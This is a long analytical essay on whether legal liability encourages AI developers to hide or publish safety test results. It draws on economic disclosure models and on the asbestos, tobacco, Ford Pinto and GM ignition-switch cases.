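In the model, a firm would still choose openness if secrecy did little to weaken plaintiffs' cases. It would pay an auditor to prove that it hides nothing, because buyers would then stop discounting its products. Daughety and Reinganum saw few if any firms doing this for product safety, and their one real example of such an audit, at General Electric, concerned promises about prices. They had no settlement data with which to test the model.

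In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle lawsuits brought by families in four states, the first resolutions in the wave of suits over chatbots and self-harm, according to Axios' *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026). The cases include *Garcia v. Character.AI*. Dawn reported that the companies did not disclose the terms. Undisclosed terms alone don't show that the companies paid the families to keep quiet about test results, and the families' allegations were already public.

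### Who makes the argument about AI

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) state this view most directly in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents. They write that companies and insurers trying to limit liability sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, so forensic findings are "buried to avoid creating evidence of negligence". Their evidence is a 2022 study of legal privilege in cybersecurity. They see no reason why AI would be different, but they give no example from AI, and they are discussing investigations after an accident, not tests before release.

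The passage also weakens the hope that insurers will reveal failure rates, because an insurer that will have to pay a claim has much the same interest as the developer in keeping damaging findings out of writing. Trout, the lead author, had earlier proposed compulsory insurance for AI developers, and Weil is a listed contributor, though the report notes that not all contributors endorse every claim. Trout and colleagues would keep liability, but they recommend compulsory disclosure of severe incidents, clearer statutes on who is liable, and changes to discovery rules so that companies don't gain by hiding or destroying incident data.

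Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, is much more hostile to tort law, but he doesn't argue that liability makes developers hide what they know. He objects to it on grounds of innovation, cost and unpredictability. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he argues that American innovation has flourished where liability is limited, and gives vaccines, rocket launches and software as examples. He also complains of "casino dynamics", in which a few lucky litigants win large sums, and expects judges to keep widening any rule they start with.

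Ball's alternative is to let developers and business customers divide the risk by contract, perhaps with AI systems negotiating the terms, and to shield participating developers from tort claims. A hospital would get worse terms than a florist. Such a system would probably need minimum transparency requirements, he writes, something like a model card covering reliability and test performance, because customers need that information to price the risk. So Ball doesn't assume that developers shielded from lawsuits would disclose enough voluntarily.

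### What the developer should have known

The main reply to this view is that a company is also liable for what it should have known. *Operational Agency* (2026) cites *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case in which a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert. Courts can also treat deliberate ignorance as actual knowledge. Under the Supreme Court's test in the patent case *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the company must have believed that a fact was highly probable and taken deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. An email reading "don't test on children, legal will hate it" might meet that test, but the mere fact that nobody proposed testing on children would not.

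Even with these rules, skipping the test helps the developer. Suppose the family has a 70% chance of proving that a competent company would have tested on children, and a separate 70% chance of proving that the test would have exposed the problem. The family would then prove both about half the time, whereas the engineer's email would settle both points. And if a court finds only that the developer should have known about the problem, the family can normally recover ordinary damages but not punitive ones.

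Proving what the test would have shown is harder for some products than for others. It may be easy for the fracture software, because an expert with access to the same version could run 1,000 children's scans through it and expect about 60 errors. If the weakness is well known, the plaintiff may not need a new test. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that invented citations in AI legal research are a foreseeable engineering risk, although it accepts that, for now, the lawyer who signs the filing is responsible for it.

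If an agent wipes a customer's database once in 100,000 tasks, an expert would need about 300,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it happen, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. Trout and colleagues warn that without logs, even an insurer investigating a claim has little evidence beyond the policyholder's account.

There seem to be no statistics on how often plaintiffs prove what an unrun test would have shown. Verdicts would be a poor guide anyway, because a lawyer working for a share of the damages usually turns down a case that depends on reconstructing research the developer never did.

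## Whether silence pays under each liability rule

A hospital that sees no published test result can't tell whether the developer never ran the test or is hiding a bad result. Whether hiding a bad result is profitable depends on what hospitals conclude from the silence and on who bears the loss when the software fails. Around 1980, economists began to model how buyers interpret such silence, and they later added liability to the models.

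### Why silence can look like the worst news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller with a box containing between 0 and 100 apples. The buyer can't look inside but knows the seller has counted them. The seller can't lie, because anyone can count the apples after the sale, but he can say as little as he likes. If he says "at least six apples", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. If he says nothing, the buyer assumes the box is empty. Every seller therefore does best to state the exact number.

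Economists call this result unravelling. Suppose six developers sell fracture-detection software with error rates of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 in 100, and hospitals know that all six have measured their rates but not which developer has which rate. If nobody publishes, hospitals assume each developer's rate is the average, 3.5. The three best developers beat that average, so they publish. The average among the other three is 5, so the developer with 4 in 100 publishes too, and then the one with 5. Only the worst developer stays silent, and hospitals can work out its rate.

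A vague warning helps a developer no more than silence does. "May produce inaccurate results" is true of all six products, so a hospital that reasoned like Grossman's buyer would read it as 6 in 100. Milgrom (1981) makes a similar argument in *Good News and Bad News*, where buyers expect that anything a salesman withholds about his product is unfavourable.

Unravelling doesn't depend on liability, because developers disclose to protect their prices. If it worked well in practice, moving liability would hardly affect disclosure. But Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, point out that consumers respond when the law forces firms to disclose. Full unravelling can't explain this, since buyers would already have known the information. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, adds that inferior products sometimes sell at prices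 that informed buyers would never pay.

Grossman also considers products whose quality is too expensive to describe or check. If buyers can see when the product breaks down, a full warranty can replace a description of its quality, and buyers take anything less than a full warranty as a sign that the seller is trying to mislead them. By that reasoning, hospitals should be very suspicious of software sold "as is". Strict liability with full compensation works like a full warranty that the law attaches to every sale, so the buyer can decide whether the product is worth its price without knowing the failure rate.

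### Firms that never ran the test

Unravelling depends on buyers knowing that the seller knows the product's risk. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) drops that condition. In its model, firms don't initially know how dangerous their products are, but each can pay for a test that reveals its product's expected harm, meaning the residual risk per unit sold. Testing costs some firms more than others, so only some do it. Buyers know how risk varies across products but can't see whether a particular firm has tested, and a firm that hasn't tested can't prove it.

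This lets a firm with a bad result pass for one that never looked. Let h be the expected harm from the firm's product, and E(h|N) the expected harm that buyers attribute to a firm that discloses nothing. A firm that has tested discloses only if

h < E(h|N)

The buyers' belief about silent firms is a weighted average:

E(h|N) = q × E(h) + (1 − q) × E(h | h ≥ E(h|N))

Here q is the share of silent firms that never tested, and E(h) is the average harm across all products. The last term is the average harm among firms whose results were bad enough to hide. The untested firms lower the harm expected from a silent firm, so a firm with a very bad result does better by staying silent than by disclosing it.

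The following numbers are an illustration built on this model, not results from the paper. Many developers each sell software that reads a different kind of scan. For now, hospitals pay for missed diagnoses and developers owe nothing. The value of a reading to a hospital varies evenly from $0 to $100, and producing one costs the developer nothing. Expected harm is either $10 or $50 a scan, with equal chance. ($50 is the residual risk of the fracture software in the original hospital example.)

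A hospital buys a reading if its value is at least the price plus the harm the hospital expects. A developer whose buyers expect harm of h does best to charge (100 − h)/2. Its profit, averaged over all potential scans including those for which no hospital buys a reading, is

profit = (100 − h)² / 400

| Harm that hospitals expect | Best price | Share of potential scans sold | Profit per potential scan |
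|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $45.00 | 45% | $20.25 |
| $30 (the average) | $35.00 | 35% | $12.25 |
| $36.67 (a silent developer) | $31.67 | 32% | $10.03 |
| $50 | $25.00 | 25% | $6.25 |

The $36.67 assumes that half the developers test and that half of those find $50 and say nothing. Of every three silent developers, two never tested and one is hiding a bad result, so hospitals expect the average of two $30s and one $50. A developer with a bad result gains $3.78 by hiding it, because it earns $10.03 by staying silent and would earn $6.25 by publishing. Honest untested developers bear part of the cost, since they would earn $12.25 if hospitals believed they had not tested.

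The gain from hiding a result shrinks as testing becomes more common. If only 10% of developers test, a developer gains $5.63 by hiding its result, because hospitals have little reason to suspect a silent developer. The gain falls to $0.94 if 90% test and to zero if everyone does, in which case Grossman's result holds again. A developer therefore gains little by withholding its score on a benchmark that every rival runs. It can more safely hide a result that nobody expects it to have, such as a breakdown of errors by patient age.

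### What a test is worth

The freedom to hide bad news makes testing more attractive. A developer that tests has an even chance of good news, which raises its profit from $10.03 to $20.25. If the news is bad, it keeps quiet and loses only the cost of the test. The test is worth $5.11 to the developer (half of the $10.22 gain). For half the developers to test, as assumed above, the test must cost less than $5.11 for half of them.

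If the law required disclosure of every result, hospitals would believe that a silent developer had no result to report, and they would expect harm of $30. A good result would raise the developer's profit from $12.25 to $20.25, but a bad one would cut it to $6.25. The test would be worth only $1.00, so a developer would no longer run it if it cost $3. Dahm, González and Porteiro find the same trade-off when an agency looks for hidden results and fines the firms it catches: stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but discourages firms from looking for information.

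More testing isn't always better, because a test can cost more than it is worth to society. In the illustration, the test is worth at most $2.00 to society, so a developer that spends $3 on it wastes money even though it profits. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell 1994) concluded that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and that sellers should be required to disclose. Polinsky and Shavell find that either regime can be better, largely because firms in their model generally capture only part of what information is worth to buyers. When values are evenly spread, as here, firms capture exactly half under mandatory disclosure, so the test is worth $1.00 to the developer. In contrast, the seller has all the bargaining power in Shavell's earlier model, as *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat 2017) points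 out.

Bar-Gill and Porat also question the assumption that a seller knows no more than the buyer before testing. Their example is a homeowner who suspects there is water under the foundations and could hire a surveyor to find out. If the law makes her hand over the survey, she may prefer not to commission one, so that buyers assume her house is average. Sellers with the strongest suspicions skip the survey, even though a buyer could use the bad news to fix the damage. A developer that suspects its software performs badly on children is in much the same position. In the basic version of Bar-Gill and Porat's model, making disclosure voluntary doesn't help, because sellers who find water don't mention it.

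The cost of testing also matters. In *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1984) studied firms that test their own products, and assumed that testing is free. If it is, and buyers are sceptical, a firm has no innocent excuse for lacking a result, so it has to test and publish. Testing may be nearly free when it only involves sorting existing test scans by age, which takes an engineer an afternoon, but a trial in which an AI agent works unattended for months is expensive.

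A hospital could also ask whether the developer has tested the software on children and what it found. Bar-Gill and Porat observe that if the law requires a truthful answer, asking the question turns voluntary disclosure into mandatory disclosure. A large hospital group can put such questions in its tender documents, but a small clinic that clicks through standard terms probably can't. Polinsky and Shavell assume that a private auditor could not prove that a firm never tested, while the state has a better chance because it can compel testimony under oath.

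The developer also chooses which test to run. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, conclude that when sellers choose the test, simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate the market. A hospital would then see "certified for wrist fractures" on the label, which gives a doctor much less information than "wrong on 2 of 100 adult wrist scans".

### The same software when the developer pays

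Polinsky and Shavell then add liability to their model. Under negligence, every firm takes the care that courts demand, because that is cheaper than paying damages, and so owes nothing for the harm that remains. Hospitals still bear the residual risk and care about its size, and they still can't tell which developers have tested, so hiding a $50 result gains the developer $3.78, the same as without liability.

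This result is a serious problem for the hope that lawsuits will make developers candid, since American law mostly relies on negligence or on defect rules that come close to it. But the result concerns negligence in making the product, not failure-to-warn claims, because Polinsky and Shavell say in a footnote that they are not discussing negligent failure to disclose. They also assume that courts set the standard perfectly and firms always meet it. If courts make mistakes, even a careful developer will sometimes have to pay damages.

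Under strict liability with full compensation, the hospital gets back whatever it loses, so it considers only the price. The developer treats the harm as a cost of production. If it knows the harm is $50, it charges $75, sells readings for 25% of potential scans and earns $6.25, whether or not it publishes the test. In the abstract of a 2006 version of the paper, Polinsky and Shavell describe such firms as "indifferent about revealing information concerning product risk". Hospitals don't learn the failure rate, but they buy fewer readings from dangerous software because it costs more.

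Strict liability also cuts the value of the test from $5.11 to $1.00, the same drop as under mandatory disclosure. The remaining $1.00 comes from better pricing, because a developer that knows the harm can charge $55 or $75 accordingly, while one that doesn't know charges $65. This drop is weak evidence that liable developers will stop testing, because firms in Polinsky and Shavell's model choose their safety precautions before they learn the test result. Real developers also test to find and fix faults, and they have more reason to do so if they pay for the injuries.

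The analysis depends most on the assumption of full compensation, which is also its least realistic assumption. Victims may not realise that software caused the injury or may be unable to prove it, and those who do recover damages usually pay their own lawyers. In the next table, the developer expects to pay for only part of the harm, the hospital bears the rest, and hospitals' belief about silent developers stays at $36.67.

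| Share of harm the developer pays | Profit if it publishes the $50 result | Profit if it stays silent | Gain from hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6.25 | $10.03 | $3.78 |
| 25% | $6.25 | $9.00 | $2.75 |
| 50% | $6.25 | $8.03 | $1.78 |
| 75% | $6.25 | $7.11 | $0.86 |
| 100% | $6.25 | $6.25 | $0.00 |

Moving liability to the developer steadily reduces what it gains by hiding residual risk, but so far it gains nothing by publishing. A developer that pays for half the harm still has nearly half its original motive to stay silent. Even a small remaining gain could be enough to keep it silent, because it may also worry about how a published figure would look in court.

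### Warnings that users can act on

The hospitals above can only decide whether to buy, but in practice a doctor who knows which kinds of scan the software fails on can check those more carefully. Polinsky and Shavell discuss this in their conclusion, without working through the mathematics, and it changes their answer on strict liability. A strictly liable firm then wants to reveal even bad news, because it pays for harm that informed users could have prevented.

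Suppose that publishing the $50 result, with details of which scans go wrong, lets doctors prevent two of every ten injuries. That prevents $10 of harm per scan and costs hospitals $4 in doctors' time. A strictly liable developer then pays $40 in damages per scan instead of $50, while hospitals will pay $4 less for each reading. The developer's profit rises from $6.25 to $7.84, so it would lose $1.59 by staying silent.

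A developer that isn't liable gets the same $7.84 by publishing, because hospitals now face $40 of harm and $4 of extra work. But it stays silent, because it can earn $10.03 when hospitals can't tell it apart from untested developers. Polinsky and Shavell accept that useful precautions give firms some extra reason to disclose even without liability, but they still expect firms to hide news that is bad enough.

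This is the strongest support in the economic models for the view that liability makes developers candid. But a user who gets full compensation has no financial reason to be careful, so Polinsky and Shavell would excuse the firm from liability if the user failed to take reasonable care (the defence of contributory negligence). A law that moved the entire loss to the developer without this defence would weaken the developer's reason to publish.

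### Reading risk from the price

The table of partial liability overlooks that a developer's price can reveal a bad test result. A developer that knows the harm is $50 a scan, and expects to pay half of it, has a cost of $25 a scan, while an untested developer expects to pay $15. If each set its own best price, the first would charge $53.33 and the second $48.33, so an alert hospital could tell them apart. If the developer with the bad result charged $48.33 instead, it would still gain by hiding the result, but the gain would be $1.53 rather than the $1.78 in the table.

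In *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, Daughety and Reinganum (2006) model a firm that already knows whether its product is safe or risky and can prove this only by paying for independent verification. If it doesn't, buyers try to infer the risk from the price, as they do in the same economists' "Secrecy and Safety". Daughety and Reinganum criticise earlier work, including Polinsky and Shavell's, for assuming either that price can't reveal safety or that buyers no longer care about safety.

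A price reveals safety only if a risky developer would gain nothing by copying it. Under heavy liability, a safe developer can deter copying by charging less, because it pays less in damages on each sale. In the scan example, if developers pay half the harm, safe and risky developers would both charge $50 when buyers can see how safe each one is. When buyers can't see this, the safe developer has to cut its price to $35.51 to show that it is safe. A risky developer, which pays $25 a scan in damages, would earn no more at that price than at $50. The cut lowers the safe developer's profit from $20.25 to $18.15, so it would pay up to $2.10 for verification that let it avoid the cut.

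Daughety and Reinganum conclude that such disclosure can be socially excessive. Buyers can already infer safety from the low price, and verification mainly lets the safe developer raise its price back to $50. The conclusion rests on the model's assumption that buyers can't take precautions and so have no other use for the figures. It will seem odd to anyone who wants doctors to have them.

If the firm pays nothing for harm and safe products cost more to make, the safe firm has to charge more to distinguish itself from a risky one. Suppose the safer software costs $10 more per reading. A safe developer would charge $50 if buyers knew its safety, but without verification it has to charge about $82, and it then sells readings for fewer than 8% of potential scans. It earns $5.49, less than the $6.25 that a risky developer earns, so it has little reason to make the software safe. Daughety and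 Reinganum find that a disclosure rule may help here. The safe firm will pay for verification only up to the profit it gains, although its customers would benefit too.

Daughety and Reinganum's model has a single seller, whose buyers understand exactly how price depends on safety. They can therefore infer a product's risk from its price, so silence never hides that risk, whoever is liable. This is hard to believe of hospital software, because developers change their prices for many reasons, including the cost of computing power and competition from rivals. Daughety and Reinganum relax the assumption about buyers by adding a few naive ones. Firms then have less reason to disclose if these buyers always assume that a product is safe, and more if they always assume that it is dangerous.

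### Damages for the silence itself

Failure-to-warn claims penalise silence as well as injury. Dye finds that larger damages for withholding information can reduce disclosure, though one would expect them to increase it. In Dye's model, a seller sometimes receives private information about the value of what he is selling and has a duty to reveal it. If an investigator later discovers that he withheld it, he pays the buyer a multiple of the overcharge, which is the difference between what she paid and what she would have paid had she known.

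Such damages raise the price a silent seller can charge, because the buyer may get money back if he turns out to have hidden something. Silence becomes more profitable, so more sellers choose it. If half of all sellers have private information and there are no damages, Dye's formula implies that informed sellers withhold it about 39% of the time. If investigators catch half of those who withhold and make each one refund the overcharge, the figure rises to about 44%.

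The effect is small, and it holds only while expected damages are below the overcharge. Once they exceed it, a seller with bad news is better off revealing it. Failure-to-warn damages in an injury case could easily be that large, because they cover the injury as well as the inflated price. Under the rule where developers owe nothing as long as they disclose, a silent developer sells readings for about 32% of potential scans. If a court would make it pay the full $50 of harm on each of those scans, a 1 in 4 chance of paying would wipe out the $3.78 it gains by hiding, ignoring any rise in what hospitals would pay. For a product sold to millions of people who each lose a few dollars, damages might never exceed the overcharge.

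*No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) studies a related problem in financial markets, where shareholders may sue a company for failing to reveal bad news. It finds that this risk discourages companies from announcing good news, presumably because silence alarms investors less when companies can be sued for withholding bad news. But it also concludes that stricter law may be an efficient way to increase the flow of information. Dye's result is therefore a reason to check how large the damages are, not a general case against them.

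Dye's seller can also escape the duty by not acquiring the information, just as a developer can by not funding a test.

### Patients, bystanders and scans already sold

In all these models, the buyer is also the person who gets hurt. Bystanders don't buy the product, so the risk to them doesn't affect what buyers will pay. Suppose an AI agent causes $50 of expected harm per task, all of it damage to strangers' computers. Without liability, the developer charges $50 a task, sells to half its potential customers and earns $25 per potential customer. Under full strict liability, it charges $75, sells to a quarter of them and earns $6.25. Publishing the risk changes neither result. Liability halves the number of tasks, and so the expected harm, but gives the developer no reason to disclose the risk.

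The models also leave out lawsuits and documents, the main worries of people who fear concealment. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a published test never helps a plaintiff, because under full strict liability she doesn't need help. Daughety and Reinganum's model comes closer to the problem. If buyers know the risk, the firm's profit doesn't depend on how the loss is divided, because buyers pay more when they expect more compensation. On that reasoning, a developer wouldn't mind publishing a report that helped its customers sue, since it could charge them for the stronger claim.

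This fails in the case of the nine-year-old with the missed fracture. Her family didn't buy the software, and the hospital won't pay extra so that her family can win a larger award. The sale also came before the lawsuit. Suppose the developer has sold 10,000 readings, each with $50 of expected harm, and injured patients recover half their losses on average. If a written test result raised that share to 90%, the developer would face another $20 in costs per reading, or $200,000 in total, and could not raise the price of readings it had already sold. Legal fees and punitive damages would add to that.

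A developer that discovers a fault after release therefore has a reason to conceal it that a developer deciding before its first sale does not. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes participants' concern that developers, evaluators and government bodies may have strong reasons to suppress information about a risk nobody can fix yet, unless they are protected when they disclose it. Whether the loss is close to $200,000 depends on how much a written result improves a plaintiff's chances.

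## Whether courts punish written knowledge of a hazard

Makers of asbestos, cigarettes and cars all held damaging internal records that eventually reached court, so their histories give some idea of how much such records help plaintiffs. The timing of their silence also matters, because a company that hid a hazard before anyone was likely to sue over it was probably not reacting to liability.

### Asbestos

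In 1933 Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos company, settled eleven employees' lawsuits over asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, on condition that their lawyer bring no more. Two years later a trade magazine asked to write about the disease. Sumner Simpson, who ran another manufacturer, told Johns-Manville's lawyer that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are", and the lawyer agreed. In 1936 the companies began paying for animal research on the understanding that they would decide what to publish. The version published in 1951 left out the tumours the researchers had found in mice.

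Those early employee lawsuits may have encouraged the companies to keep quiet. But workers' compensation laws soon replaced most such claims, and insulation workers did not sue manufacturers in large numbers until the 1970s. The companies had little to fear from courts for most of the years they kept quiet. Plaintiffs' lawyers obtained Simpson's letters in 1977, and juries later began to award punitive damages against Johns-Manville.

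The New Jersey Supreme Court's *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982) involved pipefitters, power company workers and others who had worked with asbestos, some since the 1930s. The makers said they could not have warned these workers because, until the 1960s, doctors thought asbestos endangered only people in textile mills that used it. A Texas judge had already concluded that the industry could be charged with knowledge by the mid-1930s. The New Jersey court assumed the makers' account was true but refused to accept it as a defence. It reasoned that strict liability depends on whether the product was reasonably safe without a warning, and that the maker's excuse for not knowing is irrelevant.

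Under this rule, a developer gains much less by not knowing about a hazard. If the rule applied to the fracture software, the nine-year-old's family would no longer have to prove that the developer knew, or should have known, about the 6 in 100. The court expected the rule to encourage safety research, because what scientists can discover at a given time depends partly on how much industry has spent on such research. But punitive damages would still depend on what the company knew, so the engineer's email could still expose the company to them.

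Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy seven weeks after the *Beshada* decision, facing about 16,500 lawsuits. Two years later, the New Jersey Supreme Court retreated from its ruling in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984). Carol Ann Feldman's father, a doctor, had given her the antibiotic Declomycin between 1960 and 1963, and her teeth turned gray. The court held that a drug maker has to warn only of dangers it knew or should have known about. It wrote that a warning of an unknowable danger "warns one of nothing", and it confined *Beshada* to its own circumstances. LSU Law's *Guide to Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories*, a teaching note, calls *Beshada* a reaction to a cover-up and says later cases have ignored it, but a 2020 opinion from the New Jersey Courts still restates the *Beshada* rule.

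Under *Feldman*, companies still have some reason to look for hazards, because the maker, not the injured person, has to prove that the information was not reasonably available. A developer that never sorted its test scans by age would find this hard to prove, since sorting them takes an afternoon. The court also said that a substantial number of complaints from doctors or consumers would be enough to require a warning.

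In *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories*, a drug maker's letter to its regulator counted against it. Lederle made Declomycin, one of the tetracycline antibiotics. In November 1962 it proposed to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that all its tetracyclines carry a warning about tooth discoloration. The FDA agreed about the others but replied that there was practically no clinical evidence on Declomycin. Lederle sold Declomycin without the warning until December 1963, by which time eight doctors had complained. The court treated the 1962 letter as part of the overwhelming evidence that Lederle had known of the danger, and it ordered a new trial. In a later appeal of the same name, Lederle challenged a jury verdict for Feldman.

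Lederle would have had a better defence for 1963 if it had written nothing. It might still have lost, because Feldman's expert testified that the company should have started investigating in 1956, when an article reported that tetracycline accumulated in the bones and teeth of mice. The court objected to what Lederle had failed to tell doctors, not to what it had told the FDA. Lederle's own witness conceded that the company could write to doctors without approval.

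### Tobacco

In early 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, surveyed the published research and concluded that it tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. That December, after reports that cigarette tar caused tumours on the skin of mice, the heads of the main tobacco companies met in New York to plan a response. In January 1954 they ran "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, saying they believed their products were not injurious to health. Historians usually count a lawsuit filed that March as the first over smoking and lung cancer. The denials therefore came before the lawsuits, and falling sales and share prices explain them better than litigation does.

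Lawsuits had more influence on what the companies did later. In 1984 Philip Morris closed a laboratory where Victor DeNoble was studying the effects of nicotine on rats. DeNoble later told Congress that managers had worried about how the results could affect litigation. In 1985 a lawyer at Brown & Williamson proposed removing research files that he classed as "deadwood", and advised that nobody make notes about it. Lawyers also used privilege to withhold research from plaintiffs.

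The companies did all this while winning in court. For about forty years they paid smokers almost nothing, largely because juries thought smokers had chosen the risk. The warning that Congress had required on every pack since 1966 also helped the companies. In *Cipollone v. Liggett* (1992), the US Supreme Court held that federal law blocked many claims that they should have said more in their later advertising. So a firm may hide research because a lawsuit might harm it, even if it has never lost one.

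The tobacco companies were right to fear their documents. In 1994 someone leaked thousands of pages from Brown & Williamson, and a lawsuit by the state of Minnesota then forced the industry to hand over tens of millions more. In 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. The documents were only part of the reason they settled. The states were suing for their own medical costs, so the companies could hardly argue that the plaintiffs had chosen to smoke.

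### The Ford Pinto

In 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway and another car hit it from behind at about 30 miles an hour, rupturing the fuel tank. The driver, Lilly Gray, died, and her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, was badly burned. A jury awarded him $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. The California Court of Appeal upheld the reduced award in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981).

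The jurors had seen many of Ford's internal documents. Ford had crash-tested prototypes and found that the fuel tank leaked in rear impacts at about 20 miles an hour. Its engineers had priced several remedies. The court described a set of changes costing $15.30 a car that would have protected the tank in a collision at 34 to 38 miles an hour. A planning report recommended delaying changes until 1976 to save $20.9 million.

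Most people know a different story. In 1977 the magazine *Mother Jones* published a Ford memo that compared the cost of a safety part with the value of the lives it would save:

- Cost: $11 × 12.5 million vehicles = $137.5 million
- Benefit: 180 deaths at $200,000, 180 burn injuries at $67,000 and 2,100 burned vehicles at $700, or about $49.5 million

*The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), by the law professor Gary Schwartz, corrects the popular account that Ford used this sum to decide to let Pinto drivers burn. Ford had prepared the memo for the federal road safety regulator and had taken the value of a life from the regulator's own work. The memo dealt with fuel leaks in rollovers of cars and light trucks generally, not with Pintos hit from behind. The judge kept it out of Grimshaw's trial. Schwartz also found records of 27 deaths in rear-end Pinto fires, while the magazine had estimated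 at least 500. The myth has lasted. A columnist for WardsAuto, a trade publication, repeated it while writing about Toyota and corrected himself after a Ford manager contacted him.

Schwartz's correction doesn't clear Ford, because the documents the jury did see were about the Pinto itself. Grimshaw's lawyers could have proved the tank was weak by crashing a few Pintos, but they needed Ford's records to prove that Ford knew about it. Ford fared better when Indiana prosecuted it for reckless homicide after three young women died in a Pinto in 1978. Richard Epstein, a law professor who wrote about the trial in 1980, describes steady hostile publicity beforehand, including reports of what Ford's own tests had shown. The judge excluded many of Ford's internal documents and the jury acquitted, although the prosecutors also had to meet the higher criminal standard of proof.

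Ford's engineers made these records when courts had barely begun to hold carmakers responsible for how a car performs in a crash, which may be why the records were so frank. Ford was also silent towards buyers in those years, and fear of lawsuits is unlikely to explain that.

### How jurors react to a company that did the sums

In a 1973 memo, General Motors (GM) engineer Edward Ivey multiplied 500 deaths a year in vehicle fires by $200,000 a life, then divided by the 41 million GM cars on the road to get about $2.40 a car. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered GM to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages to people severely burned in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu. The judge later reduced this to about $1.1 billion. Viscusi, an economist who studies risk, attributes the jury's award partly to GM's analysis of fire risks and of the cost of changing the design.

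Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tested whether jurors punish companies for weighing cost against safety. He gave almost 500 jury-eligible people accounts of a car accident that differed in whether and how the company had analysed the risk beforehand. Participants who read about a company that had weighed cost against safety were more likely to award punitive damages, and a sound analysis did not protect the company.

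Companies also faced larger penalties when they used the fairly high values of life that government agencies use. *Corporate Risk Analysis* attributes this to anchoring, meaning that jurors took the company's figure as a starting point for their own.

In a made-up example, one carmaker values a life at $1 million and another at $3 million. Only the second makes a repair that costs $2 million for each life it saves, so its cars are safer. Both then reject another repair that costs $4 million per life, and someone dies whom it would have saved. On Viscusi's results, the second carmaker should expect the larger award against it, which is perverse because its cars are safer.

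Robert MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, replied that this should surprise nobody after the outcry over the Pinto. He retold the story of the eleven-dollar part, which he thought people remembered well.

In a follow-up study in *Punitive Damages* (2002), Viscusi found that mock jurors again punished companies for balancing risk against cost, but the amounts varied with how the trial presented the analysis, so a good defence lawyer can probably reduce the award. Another follow-up, *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, found that a sample of state judges made fewer mistakes than the jurors did. Judges can also cut an award, as they did in the cases against Ford and GM.

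People reading a short account alone don't deliberate as a jury does, although related experiments found that awards grew larger and more erratic after group deliberation. The oil company Exxon helped pay for mock-jury research of this kind while fighting a huge punitive award, so the Supreme Court declined to rely on that research in *Exxon Shipping v. Baker* (2008). Real punitive awards are also rare. Michael Rustad, a law professor, found only 355 in product liability cases between 1965 and 1990.

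Another limitation for AI developers is that Viscusi varied what the company had analysed, not what it had told its customers. His experiments give companies a good reason not to write in an email that a fix would cost more than the injuries, but they don't show how jurors would treat a developer that printed "wrong on 2 of 100 adult wrist scans" on the label.

### GM's ignition switch and the words to avoid

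In the late 1990s GM patented an ignition switch meant to be cheaper and less likely to fail, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). The switch turned so easily that a knock from the driver's knee could move it out of the "run" position, which cut the engine and could stop the airbags from working. GM told regulators about the defect in February 2014 and eventually recalled 2,190,934 vehicles in the United States.

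GM hired Anton Valukas, a lawyer at Jenner & Block, to find out why this had taken so long. His team reviewed 41 million documents and held 350 interviews, according to Insurance Journal's *GM Report Uncovers 11 Years of Mishandling Ignition Switch* (2014). Much of what the team found looks more like confusion than concealment. When reporters complained in 2005 that the Chevrolet Cobalt stalled, two safety managers drove one around a company parking lot, and one of them rubbed her jeans against the key fob to see if the engine would cut out. Engineers treated stalling as a customer convenience issue because they didn't know it disabled the airbags. In 2006 the switch's designer, Raymond DeGiorgio, approved a better version but kept the old part number, which misled colleagues who later investigated the crashes.

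GM's training slides are better evidence of what liability does to records. NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014), an agreement between GM and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, reproduces slides from a session for engineers in January 2008. They list dozens of words to avoid, from "deathtrap" and "rolling sarcophagus" to "dangerous", "defect" and "safety related". They also offer replacements:

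| Instead of | Write |
|---|---|
| Defect | Does not perform to design |
| Failed | Broke and separated 10 mm |
| Problem | Issue, condition or matter |
| Safety | Has potential safety implications |

Some of this is good advice. "Broke and separated 10 mm" is more informative to the next engineer than "failed", and in the slides GM also asks employees to be factual and to follow up any risk they identify. By that standard, an employee could write "6 in 100 wrong on children's wrists" but not "we shouldn't release this for children". But GM was discouraging its engineers from using the words "defect" and "safety", which trigger a reporting duty. A carmaker has to notify the regulator within five working days of deciding that a vehicle has a defect related to safety.

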